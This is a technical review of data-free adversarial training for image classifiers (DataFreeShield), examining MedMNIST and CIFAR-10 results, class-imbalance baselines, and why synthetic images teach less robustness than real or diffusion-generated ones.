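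The attack results are less concerning than on CIFAR-10. The data-free models score at most 6.3 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD-10, compared with almost 13 points for the data-free WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. None of the modified attacks on the four medical subsets beat AutoAttack. But Lee and colleagues report results for the two adaptive attacks, their strongest check on AutoAttack, only for CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

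### The near-ties on Derma and Tissue

Lee and colleagues present Derma as the dataset on which their method almost matches training on the original data. The class counts suggest that this result is less impressive than it looks. Derma's images come from HAM10000, a public collection of 10,015 close-up images of pigmented skin lesions described by Tschandl, Rosendahl and Kittler in *The HAM10000 dataset* (2018). The class table in *Evaluation of Big Data based CNN Models in Classification of Skin Lesions* (2020) lists 6,705 of these images (67%) as nevi, or ordinary moles.

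Yang and colleagues split the collection 7:1:2 into training, validation and test images, so the share of nevi in the test set is probably within a point or two of 67%. A model that labels every image a nevus would therefore have about 67% clean and robust accuracy.

All four Derma models have clean accuracy within a point of that figure, and all four have *lower* robust accuracy than the constant predictor. Subtracting the constant predictor's score before taking the ratio no longer works here. With ResNet-18 it gives

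$$\frac{61.85 - 66.95}{63.01 - 66.95} = \frac{-5.10}{-3.94} = 129\%$$

which would make data-free training better than real data, when in fact it falls further below the guess. The two methods tie on Derma mainly because neither learned much robustness that this measure can detect.

None of the four models gives every image the same label, since attacks lower their accuracy by 4 to 10 points. They probably answer "nevus" for most images and something else for a minority. Which images fall in that minority matters, because HAM10000 also contains 1,113 melanomas, about one image in nine, and a model can miss all of them and still score 67%. Lee and colleagues don't report accuracy by class.

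On Tissue, the data-free ResNet-18 has 32.07% clean accuracy and 31.57% robust accuracy, so attacks change fewer than one in sixty of its correct answers. For the model trained on real data, they change about one in three. Attacking the data-free model's internal features with a larger budget of 10/255 left its accuracy at 32.07%. The model may be giving nearly the same answer for every cell, which would produce these results if about 32% of the test images belonged to one class.

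Other figures fit that explanation. On Tissue, the data-free ResNet-50 has 31.91% clean accuracy, and a ResNet-50 trained with AIT, one of the borrowed methods, has 32.08%. Three networks trained on different synthetic images would be unlikely to score within 0.2 points of one another if they had learned to recognise kidney cells, but could easily do so if each predicted the most common class. The AIT network's accuracy fell to 0.74% under AutoAttack, so its answers were uniform only on clean images.

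The published class balance is compatible with a class of this size. *Rethinking model prototyping through the MedMNIST+ dataset collection* (2024) measures balance with Shannon's equitability:

$$J = \frac{-\sum_{i=1}^{C} p_i \ln p_i}{\ln C}$$

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of images in class *i* and *C* is the number of classes. *J* is 1 when all classes are equally common and 0 when every image belongs to one class. For Tissue, *J* is 0.87 in the training, validation and test sets. With eight classes, the largest could therefore hold between about 17% and 42% of the images. A share of 32% is well within that range, but checking it would require counting the test labels, which are public.

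If the share is 32%, the real-data ResNet-18 beats the constant predictor by only about two points under attack, and the data-free one doesn't beat it at all. The 92% share recovered is then almost useless as a measure of learned robustness. The two models differ much more in clean accuracy. The real-data model classifies half the unaltered cells correctly and the data-free model less than a third, compared with 67.62% for the original classifier.

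Yang and colleagues argue that plain accuracy is a good measure for MedMNIST because none of its datasets is severely imbalanced. This is hard to accept for Derma. *Systematic comparison of semi-supervised and self-supervised learning for medical image classification* (2023) chose Tissue and Path partly because each has at least five imbalanced classes, and scored models on them by balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy within each class:

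$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\frac{\text{correct answers in class } c}{\text{images in class } c}$$

A model that always predicts the same class gets that class entirely right and the others entirely wrong, so its balanced accuracy is 1/*C*, where *C* is the number of classes. That is 12.5% on Tissue and 14.3% on Derma. Balanced accuracy under AutoAttack would show whether the two near-ties persist, and computing it would require no new training.

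### OCT

Lee and colleagues also tested an eighth subset, OCT, which contains retinal scans. They give no result for training on the original OCT images, so the share recovered is unknown, but it can't be high. DataFreeShield has 31.90% clean and 18.50% robust accuracy with ResNet-18, and 28.90% and 17.59% with ResNet-50. The original classifiers had accuracies of 80.60% and 84.90%, respectively.

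OCT is the only one of the eight medical subsets on which adversarial training on CIFAR-10 photographs gave higher robust accuracy than training on the synthetic images, at 20.90% with ResNet-18 and 19.40% with ResNet-50. With 1,000 test images, differences of about two points could easily be chance. Always predicting the most common of OCT's four classes would score at least 25%, and CIFAR-10 training and every data-free method scored below that under AutoAttack.

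The OCT results contradict Lee and colleagues' claim, in their appendix, that DataFreeShield is "the only method that provides consistently high robustness" on the additional medical datasets, which include OCT. The seven-subset table is also a somewhat too favourable summary of the medical experiments, because it omits OCT, the dataset on which the method failed most clearly.

### Are medical images harder than photographs?

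Leaving aside Derma and Tissue, eight of the ten medical shares recovered are higher than 34%. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, the share recovered is between 13% and 34%, and robust accuracy is between 4.71% and 14.79%, depending on the network. The main tables of the DataFreeShield paper give the impression that medical images are harder because the budgets differ. WRN-28-10 reaches 43.73% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 4/255, while ResNet-18 reaches 19.29% on Blood at 8/255.

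The constant predictor also complicates this comparison. Without class counts for the other five subsets, we can't calculate its exact score, but it is at least 1/*C*, as with OCT. The table below uses 1/*C* as the baseline. A higher baseline would make the corrected shares smaller, so the shares in the table are upper limits.

| Subset | Lowest possible score of the constant predictor (%) | Corrected share, ResNet-18 (%) | Corrected share, ResNet-50 (%) |
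|---|---|---|---|
| OrganC | 9.1 | at most 47 | at most 71 |
| OrganA | 9.1 | at most 50 | at most 39 |
| OrganS | 9.1 | at most 29 | at most 44 |
| Path | 11.1 | at most 37 | at most 3 |
| Blood | 12.5 | at most 12 | at most 30 |

Data-free training seems to come closer to training on real data on OrganA and OrganC than on CIFAR-10, where the best corrected share at this budget is 14%. Even if the largest class in each of these two subsets held a quarter of the images, their corrected shares would range from 22% to 62% across both networks.

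The results for Path and Blood are less certain. With ResNet-50, accuracy on Path is barely above the lowest possible guess, and always choosing the most common class might do better because Path's classes are imbalanced. On Blood, one AIT network has a clean accuracy of 19.47%, which could be the share of the largest class, much like the 32% on Tissue. If so, DataFreeShield's 19.29% with ResNet-18 is no better than a constant guess. This is speculation from a single number, but counting the labels would settle it.

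The medical and natural experiments also differ in ways that make it hard to credit the images themselves:

- **Synthetic images.** The medical runs used a sixth as many as the CIFAR-10 runs, with half as many steps of synthesis per batch. On CIFAR-10, robustness was still rising at 10,000 images, so the medical scores might improve with a larger set.
- **Networks.** Despite their similar names, ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters and ResNet-20 about 0.3 million. Only WRN-28-10, with about 36 million, is in the same class as the medical networks.
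- **Difficulty of the task.** Real-data training gives about 81% robust accuracy on OrganA and OrganC, compared with 44% on CIFAR-10. Telling a liver from a lung seems to be easier to do robustly than telling a cat from a dog.

The smaller synthetic sets and shorter synthesis probably lowered the medical scores, while the easier tasks and larger networks probably raised them. Training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 synthetic images at 8/255 would remove most of these differences, but Lee and colleagues don't report doing this.

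The size of the synthetic set relative to the real one doesn't explain why the share recovered differs among the medical subsets. For Blood, the 10,000 synthetic images are almost as many as the 11,959 real ones, yet the share recovered is among the lowest. OrganA has nearly three times as many real images as Blood, but its share is higher with both networks.

The test-time defences suggested that the ordinary classifier already had some resistance on OrganA, so the synthetic images may have added considerably less there than the 44.90% in the first table implies.

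### Adversarial training on real medical images

Lee and colleagues' real-data results for CIFAR-10 were weak, which made the share recovered look too high. Independent results on Path partly check their medical baselines. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) trained a PreActResNet-18, a close relative of ResNet-18, on the real Path images at 8/255. They were studying fast adversarial training, which saves time by replacing the usual ten-step attack with a single gradient step.

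Fast training is prone to catastrophic overfitting, in which the network learns to resist only the single-step attack used in training. Its accuracy under that attack may even rise above its clean accuracy, while its accuracy under multi-step attacks falls to almost zero, often within one pass through the data. SORA is designed to prevent this by estimating how sharply the loss curves and shortening the attack step when a long one might overshoot the nearby image with the highest loss. The next table compares these results with those of Lee and colleagues for ResNet-18.

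| Training for Path at 8/255 | Training images | Clean (%) | Robust, AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain single-step attack | Real | 36.54 | 0.42 |
| N-FGSM, single step with more random noise | Real | 74.86 | 1.90 |
| AAER, single step with a penalty on abnormal examples | Real | 81.43 | 1.89 |
| SORA, single step of adaptive size | Real | 84.88 | 35.54 |
| Lee and colleagues, PGD-10 | Real | 74.37 | 49.35 |
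| DataFreeShield, PGD-10 | Synthetic | 33.06 | 25.38 |

Three of the single-step methods trained on the real images and still ended up with far less robust accuracy than DataFreeShield did without them, so having the right data isn't enough if the training attack is poor. SORA has lower robust accuracy than the PGD-10 model but ten points higher clean accuracy, so the two make different tradeoffs between clean and robust accuracy. DataFreeShield reaches 71% of SORA's robust accuracy and 51% of the PGD-10 model's. The PGD-10 model is the better reference, because DataFreeShield also trains with PGD-10 and takes far more compute than single-step training.

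The Path baseline therefore looks more reliable than the CIFAR-10 one, but comparing it with single-step methods doesn't establish that 49.35% is the best result real images can yield. Longer or better-tuned training might raise that figure, which would lower the share that data-free training recovers.

Teymourian and colleagues also found signs that Path is a harder dataset for robust training. On CIFAR-10, SORA used the largest permitted attack step for almost all of training, which suggests that the loss was close to linear around the images. On Path, it kept readjusting the step. When they removed the adaptive step size, accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 45.56% to 17.23%, while clean accuracy rose from 84.69% to 89.93%. They attribute the difficulty of Path and Tissue to finer textures, classes that are closer together, and class imbalance.

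The DataFreeShield paper also reports a search for better settings for some rival methods. It found either none that worked on Path or only settings that did badly on other datasets such as CIFAR-10. This is a reason to doubt that DataFreeShield's fixed settings suit colon tissue as well as they suit photographs.

Training on real data has been more straightforward with other kinds of medical images. In *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification*, Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2025) combined adversarial training with data augmentation, which randomly alters training images to add variety. They compared this method with six alternatives, including each technique alone, on mammograms, X-rays and ultrasound images, and report that it was the most robust to attacks on all three. It also handled natural shifts in the data better and kept high clean accuracy.

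*Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026) reports a similar outcome for a network that assesses the quality of CT images by finding faint objects in them. Such a network helps choose scanner settings that keep the radiation dose low. Adversarial training made the network substantially more robust to two kinds of attack while preserving its performance.

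The Organ results on real data agree with these reports. Adversarial training lowered the clean accuracy of the OrganA classifier with ResNet-18 by less than one point and slightly raised that of the OrganC and OrganS classifiers. Data-free training lowered the clean accuracy of all three by between 7 and 14 points. Because training on real images adds robustness with so little loss of clean accuracy, the share of robust accuracy alone understates the disadvantage of training without them.

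### From 28 pixels to the clinic

*Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026) calls robustness a fundamental prerequisite for the widespread use of image classifiers in medicine. The MedMNIST experiments are useful as a test of training methods. They show that the same data-free procedure can succeed on one type of medical image and fail on another, and that public photographs are usually a worse substitute. They provide much less evidence about how safe a clinical system would be.

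Yang and colleagues warn that MedMNIST is not intended for clinical use, because shrinking the images may remove the signs of disease. The loss of detail varies by dataset. The Tissue images were originally only 32 by 32 pixels, though each had seven slices at different depths, which were merged into one. The Path images were 224 by 224, so the small versions have one pixel for every 64 in the original. Yang and colleagues cropped the OCT scans to squares at least 277 pixels wide before shrinking them.

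*Systematic comparison of semi-supervised and self-supervised learning* defends using 28-pixel images for Tissue and Path by pointing out that classifiers in the original MedMNIST experiments gained little at 224 pixels. ResNet-18's accuracy on Path, for example, went from 90.7% to 90.9%. This supports the choice less than it seems to, because Yang and colleagues made the 224-pixel inputs by enlarging the 28-pixel images, which restores none of the lost detail. The comparison of data-free and real-data training could be repeated on the genuine 224-pixel versions in MedMNIST+.

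There are reasons to expect a different result at full size. A 224-pixel image has 64 times as many values as a 28-pixel one, and an attacker may change each of them by the full budget. If a classifier's score is a weighted sum of pixel values, with weights *w*ᵢ, the largest change that an attacker can cause is

$$\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$$

Extra pixels therefore help the attacker if the classifier's use of fine detail increases this sum. Real networks are more complicated, but a pathologist's slide contains a lot of fine detail that matters to the diagnosis, and the synthetic images would have to reproduce it too.

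Also, only three of the eight subsets, Derma, Path and OCT, involve recognising disease. On Derma the tie is uninformative, on Path the data-free models misclassify most unaltered images, and on OCT the method failed. The three Organ subsets, which give the best evidence for data-free training, involve identifying the organ in a CT slice. Blood contains only normal cells from people without infection or blood disease.

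A large test set can also come from few patients. OrganA's 17,778 test images come from 70 CT scans, so results on it are less certain than they would be if each image came from a different patient. All 236,386 Tissue images come from three reference specimens. Yang and colleagues split the cells 7:1:2 into training, validation and test sets, so the training and test sets very likely contain cells from the same specimen. Good results on Tissue would therefore be weak evidence that a model works on tissue from a new patient, whichever images it was trained on.

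A pixel budget may not describe the most likely failures either. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) argues that changes limited only in numerical size may not resemble plausible variation between radiographs. Its attack adjusts only the text input that steers an image generator, leaving the generator and the target classifier unchanged, so that the altered X-ray still looks like an X-ray. Chest classifiers often check for several diseases at once, and one altered image can change several of their predictions. A model that withstands every change of up to 8/255 could still fail on larger changes that look natural. Data-free training uses only attacks within the pixel budget, so whether it helps against these larger changes is an open question.

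Faces are the other private domain cited in arguments for data-free training. Lee and colleagues mention face recognition as a possible target of attacks but ran no experiments on faces. The medical results are a poor guide to performance on faces, because a face classifier may have to distinguish thousands of people and none of the medical subsets has more than 11 classes. Data-free robustness dropped sharply between CIFAR-10, which has 10 classes, and CIFAR-100, which has 100.

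## Why do synthetic images teach less robustness than real ones, and when do they not?

In nearly all of the DataFreeShield experiments, data-free training fell short of training on real data. The synthetic images in these experiments came from an ordinary classifier, which retains little about what the private images look like. Experiments with image generators trained on the real data suggest that this, rather than a weakness of synthetic images in general, explains the shortfall. On CIFAR-10, training on images from one such generator produced more robustness than training on the real images.

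### Generated images alone against real images alone

In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) generated a million images with each of several models trained only on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. They labelled these images with an ordinary classifier that had 95.68% accuracy. They mostly trained on a mix of generated and real images, but the experiments relevant here used generated images alone.

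They report such runs for DDPM, a diffusion model, and BigGAN, an older type of generator trained to fool a second network, which is itself trained to tell real images from generated ones. The table compares these runs with Lee and colleagues' DataFreeShield result. All rows are for WRN-28-10 at 8/255, and the last column divides each result by the real-data result from the same study.

| Training images | What the image source learned from | Robust accuracy (%) | Share of real-data result (%) |
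|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 real | Not applicable | 54.44 | 100 |
| 1 million from DDPM | The real images | 58.43 | 107 |
| 1 million from BigGAN | The real images | 43.34 | 80 |
| 60,000 from DataFreeShield | The trained classifier | 14.79 | 34 |

DataFreeShield's images being synthetic can't explain most of its gap, because the DDPM images beat the real ones by four points. That difference is much larger than the standard deviation of 0.39 that Gowal and colleagues found across ten real-data runs.

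However, the DDPM run had twenty times as many images as the real-data run. Ouyang, Xie and Cheng (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Through the Contrastive-Guided Diffusion Process*, compared equal numbers on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They trained a diffusion model on 5,000 real digits, generated 5,000 new ones and trained a classifier on those alone. It had higher clean and robust accuracy than a classifier trained on the 5,000 real digits. MNIST is much easier than CIFAR-10, so this is limited evidence that generated photographs would also train more robust classifiers than the same number of real ones.

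The BigGAN result shows that training a generator on the right images isn't enough either. To find out why, Gowal and colleagues took 10,000 images from each generator and found each one's nearest neighbour among the training set, the test set and the other generated images, using the features of a standard image network to measure distance. If a generator reproduced the real distribution perfectly, the neighbour would be equally likely to come from any of the three. For DDPM, 29% of the neighbours came from the training set, 29% from the test set and 42% from the other generated images. For BigGAN, 70% were other BigGAN images, so the generated images were either too similar to one another or far from the real photographs.

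Realistic appearance was a less reliable predictor of how much robustness the images added. StyleGAN2, another generator, scored better than DDPM on a common measure of image quality, but its images added less robustness when mixed with real ones. Gowal and colleagues saw signs that StyleGAN2 had slightly memorised the training set. Memorised images add little to training, and they would also leak the data if it were private.

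### Why robust training needs more images

Ouyang and colleagues credit Schmidt and colleagues (2018) with showing that robust classification can require far more examples than ordinary classification, even when each class follows a simple Gaussian distribution.

Suppose an image has 10,000 pixel values. Each value averages 1 in class A and −1 in class B, but random noise with a standard deviation of 10 almost hides the difference in any one pixel. A simple classifier reverses the sign of the class B training images, then averages all the training images to get a list of weights *w*. To classify a new image, it multiplies each pixel value by the corresponding weight, adds up the results and labels the image A if the total is positive.

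With few training images, each weight is mostly noise. This barely reduces ordinary accuracy, because the errors in 10,000 weights are as likely to raise the total as to lower it, so they mostly cancel. But an attacker who knows the weights can shift every pixel in the harmful direction. These shifts add up instead of cancelling, as with the full-size medical images discussed earlier, so every error in the weights helps the attacker.

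With ε set to 0.5, the classifier's expected accuracy is approximately as follows.

| Training images | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84 | 0.1 |
| 25 | Nearly 100 | 68 |
| 100 | Nearly 100 | 99.8 |

In this example, one image is enough for fair ordinary accuracy, but robustness takes dozens. If the number of pixels grows, and the noise grows just enough to keep the ordinary task equally hard, the number of images needed for robustness rises with the square root of the number of pixels, which is where the square root in Carmon and colleagues' formula comes from. Deep networks and photographs are much more complicated, but the example explains why a synthetic set that is good enough to copy a classifier's ordinary behaviour may be far too small or too uniform to teach robustness.

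In this simple model, synthetic images can even be better than real ones. Ouyang and colleagues moved the centres of the two synthetic classes *c* times as far apart as the real centres. They proved that, under certain conditions on the noise and the budget, a robust error of at most 0.1% requires no more than about

$$\tilde n = \frac{288\,n}{c}\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

synthetic examples, where *n* is the number of real examples used to train the labelling classifier and *d* the number of dimensions. Doubling the separation halves the number needed. In a simulation with few examples, real data gave 68.43% robust accuracy, while synthetic data gave 76.03% at *c* = 1.5 and 46.11% at *c* = 0.5.

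The direction of the separation matters as much as its size. If the synthetic classes differ only in features that are useless against an attacker, the same theory predicts the worst possible robust error, however many examples there are. This may partly explain why classifier-derived images teach less robustness. An ordinary classifier relies on whatever features separate its training images, including ones that an attacker can easily change, and synthesis reproduces those features.

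### Overfitting to the wrong images

Adversarial training also tends to cause robust overfitting. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* describes this as robustness on test images getting worse during training while the training loss keeps falling and clean accuracy stays stable. The model keeps getting better at resisting attacks on the training images, but the improvement no longer carries over to test images.

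Lee and colleagues argue that synthetic data make this worse because the model has to generalise from synthetic images to real ones, as well as from its training sample to new images.

The BigGAN run above shows how large the second gap can be. Gowal and colleagues tested that model on new BigGAN images and on real photographs. Its robust accuracy was about 95% on the BigGAN images, 51.61 points higher than on the photographs. The model had thus learned to resist nearly all attacks, but on images that were too easy. For the model trained on DDPM images, the difference was only 5.74 points.

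The double gap also affects which training methods work. MART, a variant of adversarial training, gives extra weight to images the model gets wrong. When Lee and colleagues used it on classifier-derived CIFAR-10 images with WRN-28-10, robust accuracy at 4/255 was 0.09%, compared with 41.40% for their own loss. They suggest that MART made the model overfit to the synthetic images. That seems plausible, since a misclassified synthetic image may simply be a bad image rather than the useful hard case that a misclassified photograph often is.

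### Adding millions of generated images to the real ones

Most work with domain-trained generators keeps the real images in training. Gowal and colleagues minimise

$$\alpha\,L_{\text{real}} + (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{generated}}$$

where each *L* is the usual adversarial training loss on one set of images. At α = 1 this is ordinary adversarial training, and at α = 0 it uses only generated images. With the best α for each generator, a million images raised the robust accuracy of WRN-28-10 from 54.44% to 55.99% with BigGAN, 58.17% with StyleGAN2 and 60.73% with DDPM.

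Even very crude synthetic images helped a little when mixed with real ones. Gowal and colleagues fitted a bell-shaped distribution to the pixels of each CIFAR-10 class and sampled from it, which produces coloured blurs. Adding one blur for every four real images raised robust accuracy by 0.93 points, but the blurs lowered it when real images made up less than half the mix. Poor images may therefore be useful as a supplement to real data and still fail as a replacement for it, which is how data-free training uses them.

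The first synthetic images added bring most of the benefit. In Ouyang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, training on real images alone gave 50.42% robust accuracy. Adding 50,000 images from an accelerated diffusion model raised this to 56.29%, adding 200,000 raised it to 57.83%, and adding a million raised it to 59.85%, so the first 50,000 produced about 62% of the total gain. Guiding the diffusion model to make images more distinct from one another improved results in most cases, but by less than a point.

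*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* gives results for much larger sets. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The last column is for classifiers that were also trained to bring their internal features closer to those of the diffusion model.

| Generated images | Network | Training epochs | Clean (%) | Robust (%) | Robust with extra signal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
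| None | WRN-34-10 | 200 | 84.62 | 55.27 | 57.71 |
| 1 million | WRN-28-10 | 400 | 91.12 | 63.35 | 64.09 |
| 20 million | WRN-28-10 | 2,400 | 92.44 | 67.31 | 67.86 |
| 20 million | ViT-B/2 | 500 | 92.21 | 66.41 | 67.68 |
| 50 million | WRN-70-16 | 2,000 | 93.25 | 70.69 | Not reported |
| 50 million | ViT-B/2 | 2,000 | 94.35 | 71.31 | 72.03 |

Robustness rises with the number of images, but the rows also differ in network and length of training. With a million images, doubling the training to 800 epochs added 0.61 points by itself. ViT-B/2 gained robustness when the number of images rose from 20 to 50 million, but it also trained for four times as many epochs, so the gain can't be credited to the images alone.

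The diffusion model behind all these images learned from the same 50,000 photographs as the first row, so its fifty million images contain no new observations of the world. They seem to fill the gaps between the photographs smoothly, which adversarial training can use and ordinary augmentation doesn't do. For example, Gowal and colleagues found that when they blended pairs of photographs, the resulting image's nearest neighbour was a training image 90% of the time.

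Image quality may not be the main reason for the gain. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* cites evidence that diffusion images are easier to classify than the originals. It also finds that a classifier trained with generated images needs 11 directions in its feature space to keep 99% of its clean accuracy, compared with 14 without them. The extra signal in the last column instead raises the number, to 42 when there are no generated images.

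Synthetic images also help on other datasets, but by varying amounts. With a million DDPM images, Gowal and colleagues gained 4.07 points on SVHN and 2.48 on CIFAR-100 with WRN-28-10. On ImageNet at 4/255, five million images added only 0.86 points to a ResNet-152 and almost nothing to a ResNet-50. The 2026 ImageNet gains are larger. Four million generated images account for 4.94 points of the gain reported earlier for ConvNeXt-B and 3.26 for ViT-B/16, before the extra signal is added. Those networks started from strong pretrained weights, and the images came from a newer generator.

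These experiments cover photographs, digits and traffic signs. A hospital might be able to train a diffusion model on its slides and release the generated images instead of the originals, but success on CIFAR-10 doesn't show that 12,000 blood cell images would be enough to train a good model. Generating the images can also take a lot of compute. Ouyang and colleagues put it at more than 99 GPU days for 100 million CIFAR-10 images and point out that it rises steeply with resolution.

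### How much of the real distribution do classifier-derived images cover?

Lee and colleagues measured the diversity of their synthetic images with several standard metrics, including coverage, which they consider more exact than another metric, recall. Coverage is the share of real images that have at least one synthetic image within a small radius, set for each real image by the distance to its nearest real neighbours. A second sample of real images would score close to 1.

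The table compares fixed loss weights with the random ones that DataFreeShield uses. It lists robust accuracy in per cent at 4/255, without the gradient filter.

| Dataset and network | Coverage, fixed | Coverage, random | Robust, fixed | Robust, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 0.107 | 0.320 | 14.61 | 19.09 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-56 | 0.136 | 0.550 | 27.42 | 27.69 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 0.101 | 0.163 | 36.34 | 41.40 |
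| SVHN, ResNet-20 | 0.230 | 0.429 | 41.03 | 45.50 |
| SVHN, ResNet-56 | 0.218 | 0.521 | 54.38 | 56.54 |
| SVHN, WRN-28-10 | 0.147 | 0.232 | 59.99 | 65.66 |

For the most robust CIFAR-10 network, 84% of the real images still had no synthetic image nearby after the improvement. This is consistent with the idea that the synthetic images do not cover most of the real distribution.

But the table as a whole doesn't support a simple link between coverage and robustness. Coverage for ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10 quadrupled while robust accuracy hardly changed, yet a much smaller rise in coverage for WRN-28-10 came with a five-point gain in robust accuracy. On SVHN with ResNet-20, another way of adding variety, cutting random patches out of the synthetic images, lowered coverage to 0.198 but raised robust accuracy to 48.29%, almost three points above the result for random weights.

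One reason may be that coverage compares broad features, so a synthetic image can count as close to a real one but lack the fine pixel structure that determines how a small attack works. Network size also matters. Gowal and colleagues trained models on a mixture of 99% coloured blurs and 1% BigGAN images, then tested them on new BigGAN images. When the 1% included all ten classes, the largest network was 17 points more robust than the smallest. A large network can apparently use a few good images among many bad ones, which might explain why WRN-28-10 does best in Lee and colleagues' experiments despite its low coverage.

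The number of images is probably not the main limit. Robust accuracy with DataFreeShield levelled off at about 50,000 to 60,000 images, whereas Gowal and colleagues found that more generated images generally helped in runs of up to a million. DataFreeShield likely plateaus because every batch is optimized to match the same stored averages and variances, so new batches probably end up repeating what earlier ones contained. A diffusion model, by contrast, learns to reconstruct whole images and retains details that a classifier doesn't need.

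Gowal and colleagues also list conditions under which generated images could replace real ones for a network of unlimited capacity:

- The classifier that labels the images is correct on all realistic images.
- The generator doesn't produce images that lie within the attack budget of a real image and fool that classifier.
- The generator has some chance of producing an image close to any realistic one.

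A network of limited capacity also needs a generator whose distribution matches the real one. The labelling condition is nearly met on CIFAR-10, and perfect labels were not essential in practice. A WRN-28-10 trained with DDPM images still reached 58.15% robust accuracy when the classifier that labelled them was only 74.47% accurate.

DataFreeShield is much more likely to violate the condition about reaching every realistic image than the one about fooling the classifier. Its synthesis does change pixels to raise the score of a chosen class, much as an attack does. But images that start as noise will rarely end up within 8/255 of a real photograph, so they probably don't violate the condition about fooling the classifier as stated.

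### What closeness between distributions guarantees

It would be useful to predict from the images alone how much robustness will carry over. According to Ouyang and colleagues, *Robust learning meets generative models*, by Sehwag and colleagues, measures this transfer by the conditional Wasserstein distance between the real and synthetic distributions. This is the average distance between paired real and synthetic images of the same class, with the pairs chosen to make that average as small as possible.

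The reasoning behind a bound of this kind is short. Let *r*(*x*) be the distance from an image *x* of a given class to the nearest image that the classifier doesn't assign to that class, or zero if the classifier already gets *x* wrong. Moving *x* by some distance can't change *r* by more than that distance. So if real and synthetic classes are equally common and the average distance within the best pairs is *W*,

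$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{synthetic}}[r]\,\big| \le W$$

Suppose an attacker needs an average change of 10/255 to fool the classifier on synthetic images, and *W* is 3/255. The attacker then needs an average change of at least 7/255 on real images.

This guarantee is limited, because an average of 7/255 could mean that half the images withstand 14/255 and the other half withstand nothing, which gives 50% robust accuracy at 8/255. The bound is also useless unless *W* is small compared with the budget. Two different photographs of cats nearly always differ by much more than 8/255 in at least one pixel, so *W* is likely to be far too large for realistic sets of images. Computing *W* also requires the real images, and the bound applies to an existing classifier, so it does not guarantee that training will find a robust one.

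In *When Does Training on synthetic data provably work?*, Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026) study ordinary errors, not robustness, in a task with two classes. They assume that the same rule labels real and synthetic images. If the synthetic distribution covers every region where real images occur, and no region is too much rarer in it than in the real distribution, the usual learning guarantees still hold, though possibly at a slower rate. In a small simulation of this case, training on synthetic points worked about as well as training on real ones, but results varied more between runs when there were few points.

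The guarantee disappears if some real images lie outside the region that synthetic images cover. For example, if every synthetic image contained a watermark that barely changed its pixels and that real images lacked, a flexible enough classifier could use it to classify every synthetic image correctly and every real image incorrectly. Odunlami and colleagues prove that this can happen however small the Wasserstein distance is.

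They then tested whether real and synthetic images overlap in practice. They described photographs of four kinds of big cat and four kinds of bear in words, then had four current image generators recreate them, for a total of 32,200 images. A neural network learned to tell the recreated images from the real ones almost perfectly, though many look photorealistic to people. A perfect detector exists exactly when two distributions do not overlap, so near-perfect detection suggests that real and synthetic images overlap very little.

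Odunlami and colleagues also built the bad classifier deliberately, by training on correctly labelled synthetic images and wrongly labelled real ones. Its error rate was at most 0.5% on synthetic images and as much as 99.25% on real ones. Normal training would be unlikely to produce such a model. Across 90 networks trained normally on only synthetic images, errors on synthetic and real images rose and fell together, with a squared correlation of up to 0.92 for one generator. It is an open question why ordinary training does so much better than the worst case.

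This negative result is consistent with the distance bound. A classifier that reverses its answer between a synthetic image and a very similar real one isn't robust near the synthetic image, so the bound doesn't guarantee that it will do well. Odunlami and colleagues show that a guarantee is possible if the classifier's output can't change too quickly, because its correct answers on synthetic images then hold for some distance around them. Adversarial training imposes a similar limit, but only within the attack budget, which is far smaller than the distance between most images.

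They advise using much larger synthetic sets than one would use with real images, and validating on real data. Someone with only a private classifier can use a larger synthetic set, although DataFreeShield's plateau suggests it wouldn't help much. The data's owner would have to run the validation.

### Text-to-image generators without data from the task

A generator trained on images from the web is a middle option between one trained on the private images and no generator at all. *Adversarial Robustification via Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* uses such a generator to clean incoming images, and its defence gets a provable guarantee from randomised smoothing.

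The defence makes many copies of the incoming image and adds different random noise to each. The diffusion model removes the noise, the original classifier labels the results, and the most common label wins. If σ is the standard deviation of the noise and the winning class has a probability *p* above one half, no change with an ℓ2 length below

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the outcome, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The reason is that a small shift in the original image hardly changes the range of noisy copies, so it can't change the vote by much. In practice the defence estimates *p* from a limited number of copies, so the guarantee holds with high probability.

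For example, with pixel values from 0 to 1, σ = 0.25 and *p* = 0.9, the guaranteed radius is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32. On a CIFAR-10 image, an attack that changes all 3,072 values by 8/255 has an ℓ2 length of 1.74, more than five times that radius. If every value changes by the same amount, the guarantee covers changes of only about 1.5/255. Certified accuracy at such a radius therefore can't be compared directly with AutoAttack accuracy at 8/255. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* notes that defences with guarantees often slow classification considerably or are less robust in tests than adversarially trained models.

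As with DiffPure, success depends on whether the generator's training data includes images from the domain. Given a noisy image of a kidney cell, a generator trained on few kidney cells may produce a cell of another type or something that isn't a cell. Synthetic reference images used to adapt the generator are unlikely to supply information it lacks if the generator produced them.

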